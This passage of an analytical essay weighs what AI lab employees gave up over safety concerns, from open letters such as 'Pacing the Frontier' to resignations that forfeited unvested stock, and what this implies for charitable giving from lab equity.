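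Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all the current OpenAI employees. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of DeepMind still listed a lab as his employer. So the people with the most to lose mostly thought it too risky to sign openly, even after Vox's report had embarrassed OpenAI into changing its rules. Self-interest may have played some part, since several signers had left OpenAI and would benefit from being released from their promises. The 13 were a tiny fraction of the thousands who worked at the three labs, most of whom were probably never asked to sign.

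Three months later, more than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Such lawsuits would threaten a company's value more directly than the transparency rules in Wiener's later law.

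The risk of signing depended on the employer. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their employees who signed were publicly contradicting them. Anthropic had said, after winning amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk had supported it, so employees who signed at Anthropic and xAI were roughly in agreement with their bosses. Former employees had less to fear wherever they had worked. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024.

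Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting limits on military uses of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, and the signers' own companies were reportedly negotiating to take it up instead. The signers were in effect asking their employers to turn away a customer, which is some evidence that they would accept lower revenue for a principle. But one contract would hardly move Alphabet's share price, and someone can object to military AI without fearing that AI will cause a catastrophe.

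### Pacing the Frontier

The biggest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir. Willison later counted 1,324.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July |
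|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

At least 12 of the 18 others worked at smaller labs or at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so at most six came from xAI.

The 533 signers from Anthropic were somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of its staff in July. The range is wide because the company was growing so fast. The majority who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the letter.

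The letter was easy for most signers to support. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Dario Amodei signed it, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive about something the government might do one day. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that both companies had endorsed the statement by the next day.

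It isn't clear that the plan would hurt the share price. A slowdown that bound every lab would delay new products, but it would also protect the companies already in the lead. Critics made this point at once, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised another objection, saying of the bosses who signed, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. That argument is reasonable, but it is also a comfortable one for people who own stock in the company that keeps going.

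Seventy signers left comments, and their views varied widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down later. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Scholz's comment is much stronger evidence than his signature, because most people are reluctant to write that about their employer under their own name.

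Signing probably also took more courage at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg told the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would be "abandoning our values", and Meta's signers publicly disagreed with him, though they had some protection because Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, also signed. Across all the companies, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, asked to stay anonymous. Some may just dislike publicity, but even signing a letter endorsed by the boss seems to have felt risky to some employees.

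### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon also signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced that he was leaving. He was 27 and worked on training new models. He had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. He still thought the company's safety efforts were sincere but no longer believed any lab could build human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

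He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Mills that staff must stay for six before any stock vests. He would have reached six months in November, when the company listed.

Nobody has published the size of his grant. If it was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, waiting until November would have given him the first eighth, or $500,000. The other $3.5 million depended on years of further work, so he would have lost it by resigning early in any case. The unusual part is that he gave up the $500,000 he would have received for staying eight more weeks. Mills contrasts him with researchers at Google and elsewhere who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

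Coxon still owns OpenAI stock, so leaving Anthropic didn't make him poor or remove his financial interest in AI. The stock could also give him a motive to attack Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but he warned about the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Attention is a more plausible motive, since his post drew over 115 million views, but he couldn't have counted on that because very few resignations get such a response.

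Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger stayed. The two men seem to agree about the danger but probably disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company. Counting resignations will therefore miss most of the worried staff, and it can't show how many of those who stay would still think they do more good inside if they had no stock.

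The Wall Street Journal treated Coxon as one of the first people to leave Anthropic over safety. A safety researcher had left earlier in 2026 to write poetry, warning that the world was in peril.

### Which acts cost the most?

The table puts the acts in order of what they seem to have cost each person at the time.

| Act | Who acted | Cost to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses OpenAI's exit agreement, 2024 | 1 person | Expected to lose about $2 million, most of his family's wealth |
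| Coxon resigns from Anthropic, 2026 | 1 person | All his Anthropic equity, amount not public |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 people, 6 of them anonymous | Some risk to career and to relations with former colleagues |
| SB 1047 letter, 2024 | More than 100 people | Contradicting the employer, at OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| Letter on military AI, 2026 | Hundreds | Opposing a deal the employer reportedly wanted |
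| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | 1,134 people on the first day | Very little, except perhaps at Meta |
| Letter to reinstate Altman, 2023 | 747 people | Less than nothing for those hoping to sell shares |

Kokotajlo is listed above Coxon in this table because he had already earned his stock and it was most of his family's wealth. The order could be reversed, because Coxon's grant may have been worth more than $2 million. Some of the super PAC donors gave up more cash than many of the people in the table, so resigning doesn't always cost more than donating.

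The number of people falls steeply as the cost rises, as we would expect in almost any group, so the top of the table is a bad guide to the typical employee. If one lab employee in a thousand would give up most of her wealth rather than keep quiet, a company of Anthropic's size would have about five such people. Because reporters write about people like these, five is enough for a famous resignation every year or so, even if the median employee wouldn't give up a month's salary.

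The median employee may still care about safety. Very few people have faced a choice as stark as Kokotajlo's, between signing a document and giving up a known sum of money. Most disagreements about safety inside a lab are over smaller things, such as whether to delay a release by a week, and outsiders never hear about them.

The employees with the most stock matter more to charities than the median employee does, and there is even less evidence about them. Neither Kokotajlo nor Coxon is known to have had anything close to $40 million at stake, the average at Anthropic. An early employee with that much stock, most of it vested, faces a different choice. She could resign and keep nearly all of it, so we would learn less about her if she left. If she stayed, we couldn't tell whether the unvested stock was the reason.

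### Resignations and the pool of donors

Resigning before stock vests is some of the best evidence that concern can outweigh money, but it also removes the person who resigns from the pool of future donors. For example, a lab might have 100 employees with equal grants, 20 of them worried enough to give all their stock to AI safety groups. If half of the 20 resign before their stock vests, the most worried fall from 20% of holders to 11%, and the safety groups lose half of what they would have received, because the company keeps the unvested stock.

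This may be happening on a larger scale than the famous cases suggest. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left in the several months before August 2024. They didn't all leave over safety, and those with several years' service would have kept their vested stock. But any stock that hadn't vested when they left won't go to the causes they cared about.

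People who leave after vesting are still potential donors, and in some ways better ones, because they no longer need their manager's approval and spend less time with colleagues who own the same stock. OpenAI opened its 2025 donation round to both current and former staff. But former staff who still hold stock are still exposed to the share price. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about his locked-up equity, which was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He suspected that most of his former colleagues, busy with work, thought about their equity less than he did.

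Others move to a different lab. Jan Leike and Daniel Ziegler, two of the Anthropic employees behind the large super PAC gifts, both came from OpenAI. Ziegler signed "Right to Warn" as a former OpenAI employee, and both men signed "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI lost two employees who worried about safety, but they may be richer donors than if they had left the industry.

When Anthropic's lock-up ends in 2027, leaving will cost less for employees whose stock has mostly vested. Some who have stayed only for the money will leave, and so will some who have been unhappy about safety for years. Many will give both reasons, and what they do with their shares afterwards will be better evidence of their motives than their resignation posts.
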